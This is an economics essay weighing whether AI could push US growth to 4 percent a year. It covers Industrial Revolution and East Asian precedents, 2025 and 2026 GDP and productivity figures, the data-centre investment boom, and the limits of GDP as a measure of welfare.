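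Besiroglu's argument is convincing for office work, where a firm can use the same software for many different jobs, but weaker for physical work. A hospital that wants machines to lift patients has to buy the machines and probably alter the wards, much as factory owners had to buy electric motors and alter their factories.

### How slowly the Industrial Revolution sped growth up

According to Understanding AI's *The case for—and against—rapid AI-driven growth*, Davidson forecasts growth of 30 percent a year, treating the rise from 0.3 to 3 percent over the Industrial Revolution as a precedent for another tenfold rise. But by Davidson's dates, the earlier rise took about 500 years, so the growth rate doubled about every 150 years.

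Growth rose gradually in Britain, where the Industrial Revolution began. GDP grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1760 to 1780, 1.7 percent from 1780 to 1831 and 2.4 percent from 1831 to 1873. Much of the early growth came from extra workers and capital, and total factor productivity rose by only 0.3 percent a year between 1780 and 1831. Crafts (2020) estimates in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution* that output per worker was only 16 percent higher in 1820 than in 1770, and workers' real earnings 12 percent higher.

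Those gains were better than they look, because the population was growing three times as fast as before 1770. Crafts calculates that so many extra people would have cut real wages by about a quarter in earlier centuries.

Crafts (2021), in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, considers the lasting change in how people made inventions more important than any quick rise in productivity. If AI follows this precedent, its largest effect on growth would come from better research, and that effect could arrive long after AI has finished changing office work.

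### What Japan, South Korea and China show

Some countries have grown much faster than 4 percent for much longer than ten years. Japan's GDP grew by about 9 percent a year from 1955 to 1973, South Korea's by about 9 percent from the early 1960s to the mid-1990s, and China's by about 10 percent from 1990 to 2015. The 15.4 percent growth in Anthropic's extreme AI scenario, which the Bennett School of Public Policy post likens to China's rise, is faster than China's growth in any of those 25 years.

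These countries could copy technology that already existed elsewhere. A Japanese steelmaker in 1955 could buy or license a modern furnace and learn to run it without having to invent it. Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese income per person was a fifth of the American level in 1950 and nearly 70 percent of it in 1973. As the gap narrowed, Japan had less left to copy, and its growth fell to about 4 percent a year until 1990 and about 1 percent after that.

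Part of China's growth came from workers leaving farming, which employed about 60 percent of them in 1990 and 28 percent in 2015. If a worker produces five times as much in a town as on a farm, which is roughly what China's figures imply, that move alone added about 1.6 percentage points a year to growth for 25 years. The United States can't repeat this because fewer than 2 percent of its workers are in farming.

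Fast growth in Asia is a weak precedent for AI. Clancy accepts that it makes fast growth somewhat more plausible, but points out that nobody attributes Asia's growth to a sudden increase in intelligence.

The industrial growth of Japan and China is good evidence about physical limits. Japan raised its steel output from about 5 million tonnes in 1950 to 119 million in 1973, or 15 percent a year. China's expressways grew from about 16,000 kilometres in 2000 to about 124,000 in 2015, and its electricity production quadrupled between 2000 and 2013. Both countries did this without general-purpose robots. A country can therefore expand its roads, power plants and factories several times faster than 4 percent a year for more than a decade.

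China's rapid growth required very high investment. The country has put more than 40 percent of its GDP into new capital in most years since the early 2000s, while the United States invests a little over 20 percent. American capital is worth about 3.5 years of GDP, so making it grow by 4 percent a year instead of 2 would take roughly another 7 percent of GDP in investment. That is a lot for Americans to save or borrow, but it is less than half of the gap between the two countries' investment rates.

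China also had tens of millions of former farmers who could work in construction, and officials who could clear land quickly. In an American boom, the builders would have to be displaced office workers, or the work would have to wait for robots. Projects would also be subject to planning rules, and neither AI nor money can speed up that process by itself.

### AI spreads faster, but use is a poor guide to growth

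People have taken up AI faster than earlier technologies, largely because it runs on computers and phones they already own. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found that about 40 percent of American adults under 65 were using generative AI by August 2024, less than two years after ChatGPT appeared. Personal computers and the internet had each reached about 20 percent after two or three years.

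The share of work is a stricter measure. Korinek and colleagues estimate that by mid-2026 people used AI for about 1.4 percent of all work. That is still quick. Steam engines took 60 years to reach a similar share of Britain's capital, although the two shares measure different things.

In physical work, AI seems to be spreading at a pace more like that of the older technologies. Google began its self-driving project, now Waymo, in 2009, and in 2026 Waymo's cars account for one in every 16,500 miles driven in the United States.

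Widespread use of a new technology has not reliably raised growth. Electric motors supplied about 5 percent of American factory power around 1900 and just over half in 1919, yet total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by only 0.5 percent a year over those two decades. Productivity growth increased sharply in the next decade, while electricity's share rose to nearly 80 percent.

Computers also took time to raise productivity growth. A study of American industries from 1974 to 1991, which Crafts cites, could not show that investing in computers raised an industry's TFP growth. But in the late 1990s, the industries that used the most information technology accounted for much of the growth in output per hour. Studies of individual firms found that the gains came some time after the firms had reorganised their work.

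The number of people who use AI is a poor guide to growth in the next few years. It would be more useful to know how many clinics, builders and freight firms have redesigned their work around AI, as factory owners did with electricity when they took down the shafts that had carried power from the steam engine.

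## Whether faster growth shows in the figures yet, and whether GDP would show it

In *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026), the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimates that real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026. An annual rate is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted all year, and the economy actually grew about 1.1 percent in those three months. That pace may not last, since growth also reached an annual rate of 4.4 percent in the third quarter of 2025, then dropped to 0.5 percent in the next.

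### The latest figures

All the figures in the table are annual rates. The GDP figures for earlier quarters come from the BEA's *GDP Price Index* (2026). All but the last of the productivity figures come from the August 2026 update of the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity*, which covers American businesses up to June. The last is a Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimate for businesses outside farming, reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

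| Quarter | Real GDP | Output per hour | TFP | TFP adjusted for utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | 4.4% | 4.6% | 3.5% | 2.4% |
| Q4 2025 | 0.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| Q1 2026 | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | −2.1% |
| Q2 2026 | 2.2% | 1.2% | −0.3% | −2.2% |
| Q3 2026 | 4.3% | 3.6% | – | – |

In the first half of 2025, US GDP shrank at a rate of 0.6 percent and then grew at 3.8 percent, according to Fox Business' *US economy grew much faster than expected in the third quarter*. It grew 2.1 percent over the whole year, according to MFD.RU's *ВВП США в III квартале вырос на 4.3%* (2026). Growth over the four quarters to September 2026 was about 2.4 percent, if the figure for late 2025 still stands.

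Faster growth may not show in the figures yet, because the BEA revises its estimates often. Its estimate of growth in the first quarter of 2026 was 2.0 percent, then 1.6, 2.1 and 2.5. Khaleej Times' *US economy roars ahead in third quarter, inflation remains high in October* (2026) calls the latest quarter the fastest in three years, which can be true only if the BEA has since lowered its estimate of 4.4 percent for the third quarter of 2025.

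Statisticians have already revised their estimate of US growth in the latest quarter from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. The upward revision to investment came mainly from new price data for software, according to The Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026). If software is cheaper than they had thought, the same spending counts as more software. Lower prices explain about a third of the GDP revision, and higher spending explains the rest.

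Growth probably slowed again after September. In *Upward Revision in GDP, “Core GDP”*, Chinn (2026) reports an estimate of 2.9 percent for the fourth quarter, based on data available by late November.

Quarterly productivity figures are just as jumpy. Quartz (2026) reported that the BLS first estimated productivity growth in early 2026 at 0.8 percent, then revised that to 0.3 percent. Moran (2026), in *Productivity Growth*, recommends averaging eight quarters. That average was 2.4 percent at the end of 2025, and it never exceeded 2.0 percent in the decade before the pandemic.

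### Output from working harder

The last column of the table removes gains that come only from using people and machines more intensively. If a bakery runs its ovens for two more hours a day, it bakes more bread with the same ovens, but its methods haven't improved. Economists can't observe this intensity directly, so they infer it largely from changes in hours per worker.

In the year to June 2026, TFP rose by 1.1 percent, but the adjusted measure fell by 0.4 percent. American businesses can hardly have become worse at producing things, so some of the fall is probably measurement error. The August table also predates the BEA's September revisions, which raised GDP growth by 0.4 percentage points in the first quarter and 0.7 in the second. If all the extra output came from businesses, the adjusted figure for the year would be about zero.

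Frey bases his argument that AI won't match the computer revolution partly on two figures for late 2025. He reports that headline labour productivity grew by 1.8 percent but the San Francisco Fed's cleaner measure grew by only 0.2 percent. The 1.8 percent figure was correct when Frey wrote in May, after the BLS had revised it down from 2.8 percent in March.

The second measures TFP, not labour productivity. Frey's 0.2 percent covers a whole year, while the 1.8 percent is one quarter's growth expressed as an annual rate. The gap between them therefore doesn't show how much of the growth came from people working harder.

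The 0.2 percent figure is plausible. The August table shows adjusted TFP growing at annual rates of 2.4 and 0.3 percent in the last two quarters of 2025, so growth of 0.2 percent for the year would mean it fell at a rate of about 0.9 percent in the first half, when GDP briefly shrank. Later figures support Frey's doubts about technology more strongly than his own figures did. But labour productivity in the same table grew by a respectable 2 percent or so over the year to June 2026.

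### Three years of faster productivity growth

Li (2026), in *SF FedViews*, finds that output per hour in American business grew by 2.5 percent a year from early 2023 to mid-2026, compared with 1.5 percent from 2005 to 2022 and 3.3 percent from 1996 to 2004. Capital investment and more intensive use of people and machines account for 1.3 of the 2.5 points, nearly twice as much as before. Adjusted total factor productivity accounts for 0.7 points, up from 0.5. It grew by about 2 percent a year during the computer boom.

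There has been a real speed-up of about one point, but only 0.2 points of it came from better technology and methods. Li also found that, of the industries that use AI the most (professional services, information, finance and education), only professional services contributed more to productivity growth than before the pandemic.

The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model that sorts the past into periods of high and low growth. Using data to the end of 2025, the model estimates a 57 percent chance that the US is in a high-growth period based on labour productivity, but only 21 percent based on total factor productivity (TFP).

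The bank's economists see some reason for optimism in the 1990s. Labour productivity began to pull ahead of TFP in about mid-1996, as it has done recently, and their model would not have given a clear answer in 1997 either. Adjusted TFP has fallen for two more quarters since their analysis, which weakens the parallel.

Even a repeat of the 1990s might not produce 4 percent growth. Hours worked rose at a rate of only 0.1 percent in the third quarter of 2026. If hours kept growing that slowly and output per hour grew by 3.3 percent a year, business output would grow by about 3.4 percent a year.

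### Building data centres and using AI

Much of the recent growth comes from building things for AI rather than from using it. Business spending on equipment grew at a rate of 21.8 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest in six years. Equipment is roughly 5 percent of GDP, so this added about 1.1 points to growth before subtracting imports. Equipment spending also includes trucks, machine tools and other things that aren't for AI.

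Many of the servers come from abroad. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported servers, statisticians add $10 billion to investment and subtract $6 billion as imports, so GDP rises by the $4 billion produced in the United States. If two thirds of the extra equipment in the third quarter was imported, its net contribution to GDP growth was about 0.4 percentage points instead of 1.1.

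Imports of all kinds took 2.58 percentage points off the growth rate in that quarter. The subtraction offsets the same goods already counted as investment or consumer spending, so it doesn't mean that growth would have been 2.58 points higher without the imports.

Messer (2026), in *AI is everywhere except in the GDP numbers*, suggests taking data-centre spending out of GDP to see how weak the rest is. But GDP subtracts imports, so if the calculation leaves out spending on imported servers and still subtracts the servers as imports, it understates growth.

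A building boom raises growth only while spending keeps rising. In this invented example, half of the spending goes to imports, and all amounts are shares of GDP in year 1.

| Year | Data-centre spending | Part produced at home | Effect on growth that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | – |
| 2 | 2% | 1.0% | +0.5 points |
| 3 | 3% | 1.5% | +0.5 points |
| 4 | 3% | 1.5% | none |
| 5 | 1% | 0.5% | −1.0 points |

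In year 4, companies build as much as in year 3, and the boost to growth disappears. In year 5, they cut back and GDP loses what it had gained. The table overstates both effects if the electricians would otherwise have wired houses. Khaleej Times quotes an economist at the bank ING who similarly argues that if technology investment cools, imports will also fall, limiting the damage to GDP.

The boom may also be raising growth indirectly. Consumer spending grew at a 4.2 percent rate in the third quarter, mostly because richer households spent more after their shares gained value. Technology shares then fell sharply in November, so this source of growth could reverse too.

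After the boom ends, what the data centres add to GDP depends on how people use them. If a law firm pays $100 a month for an AI system and charges its clients the same as before, the AI company's value added rises by $100 and the law firm's falls by $100. GDP rises only if the firm handles more cases with the same staff, or if lawyers it no longer needs do useful work elsewhere.

Growth accounting counts a server as capital as soon as a company installs it. If the server doesn't yet earn much, the missing output lowers TFP. Weak TFP growth is therefore partly to be expected during a building boom, and we can infer little from it about how useful AI will be in 2030. Messer, who has spent ten years building AI at his company, expects the gains to reach the productivity figures within five to eight years, compared with 15 years for computers.

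### What experts expect

A survey published in spring 2026 asked economists, people who work in technology and professional forecasters how AI would affect the economy. *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI* (Chivers, 2026) reports that they expected significant advances in AI by 2030. In the fastest scenarios, growth could reach levels not seen since the Second World War, while a smaller share of people would be working or looking for work.

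If "not seen since the Second World War" refers to a single year, American GDP growth would have to exceed the 8.7 percent of 1950, but if it refers to a whole decade, growth would only have to exceed the 4.5 percent a year of the 1960s. Both rates are well above Acemoglu's forecast and well below Epoch AI's 20 percent.

If fewer people work, output per worker has to grow faster than GDP. The experts' fastest scenarios therefore require a larger jump in productivity than the growth figures alone suggest.

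### Free services and AI at home

GDP counts what people pay for. If a couple uses a free AI system to write a will instead of paying a lawyer $500, they can spend the $500 on something else, and the lawyer can serve another client. GDP ends up about the same, and it doesn't include the will the AI system wrote.

Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson tried to measure such benefits by asking Americans how much money they would want to give up AI tools for a month. They estimated the total benefit for 2024, beyond what users paid, at $97 billion, or about 0.3 percent of GDP. If the benefit grew tenfold in five years, GDP growth would leave out about half a percentage point a year.

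Mismeasured prices are another source of error. Software investment is roughly 2.5 percent of GDP, so if official statistics understated the yearly fall in software prices by 10 percentage points, they would miss another quarter of a point of growth. They also don't count the work of reorganising that is behind the productivity J-curve, which could hide a few tenths of a point more.

Together these errors could hide about a point of growth a year if all of them were at the high end, but they can't hide several points. For GDP to miss 2 points a year for ten years, the uncounted benefits would have to grow to about 22 percent of GDP. That is about $7 trillion a year at today's prices, or $26,000 for every American adult.

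GDP can also make the economy look better than it is, because it counts all investment, including spending that only replaces worn-out equipment. If companies had to spend 3 percent of GDP every year to replace ageing AI chips, all of that spending would count towards GDP, even though the country would have no more computing power than before.

### When GDP and prosperity part

The economist Philip Trammell makes the more basic objection that even a perfectly measured GDP can be a poor guide to which of two possible futures is better. He thinks economists could in principle fix the problems with free goods and unpaid work at home by adding the missing items to GDP.

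He accepts that GDP works well for most of the comparisons people make, since life is usually better in countries with higher GDP and in later years when GDP has risen. But he thinks that if the world could take either of two technological paths by 2046, we should often hope for the one where GDP grows more slowly.

The problem comes from weighting the growth of each good by its share of spending. The weighted average would reliably measure how much better off people are if everyone had the same tastes and spent the same share of income on each good whether rich or poor. But richer people spend a smaller share of their income on basic food.

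Trammell gives the example of an economy that at first produces only food, with output growing by 10 percent a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and people like it so much that they spend 60 percent of their income on concerts, although the number of concerts grows by only 2 percent a year. Measured growth falls from 10 percent to 5.2 percent (0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 2), even though people are better off, since they could have gone on buying only food.

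Measured growth also depends on the order of inventions. Suppose care is 20 percent of spending, and a boom in computing would make people rich enough to raise it to 50 percent. A 10 percent rise in care output adds 2 percent to measured consumption if it comes before the boom and 5 percent if it comes after. Provided that more care doesn't change what people spend on computing, the economy ends up producing the same amount of everything in either order, but measured consumption ends about 3 percent higher when the boom comes first.

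This matters most for forecasts of explosive growth. Trammell thinks that once general-purpose robots can build more of themselves, prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the other way round. He doesn't estimate how likely that is, and says that agreeing on the probabilities of future technologies is close to impossible. His argument is a good reason not to treat 4 percent growth as a measure of how much AI has improved people's lives, but it doesn't change whether growth will reach 4 percent.

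### What to look for in the next few years

The figures vary so much that averages over at least two years are the most useful. Those averages will be more informative once data-centre spending stops rising, because construction will then no longer add to growth.

If GDP growth settles at around 2 percent when that happens, and the industries that use AI most still contribute no more than before, the view that AI adds less than one percentage point a year will look right. Adjusted TFP growth would then stay between the recent 0.7 percent a year and about 1.5 percent, the top of the OECD's range for the United States.

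The same figures would fit Jones and Tonetti's slower simulation, in which growth takes until 2075 to reach 2.5 percent. GDP figures in this decade can't separate these two views. Separating them would take something like machines in every industry improving as fast as computers did, which would show up as falling equipment prices well beyond electronics.

Growth in 2028 and 2029 will matter most for testing the view that automating computer work is enough to raise growth to several percent a year, because Korinek and colleagues' scenarios hardly differ before then. In their substantial scenario, growth exceeds 5 percent in 2029. TFP is a poor test of that scenario, because most of the extra output comes from new capital. Better tests are whether growth stays high without further increases in investment, and whether pay rises faster in physical jobs than in offices.

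In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income would also fall, from about 60 percent to 45. By the BLS's measure, which covers businesses outside farming, it fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. AI may not be the cause, since the share had been falling for years before AI and profits are usually high during a boom.

Even if robots were going to cause explosive growth, it would not show in GDP for years. Earlier signs would be employers doubling their orders for general-purpose robots every year or so, and factories, warehouses and building sites producing much more with fewer hours of human work. In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American manufacturing grew at a rate of 0.3 percent, and hours worked rose by 1.0 percent.
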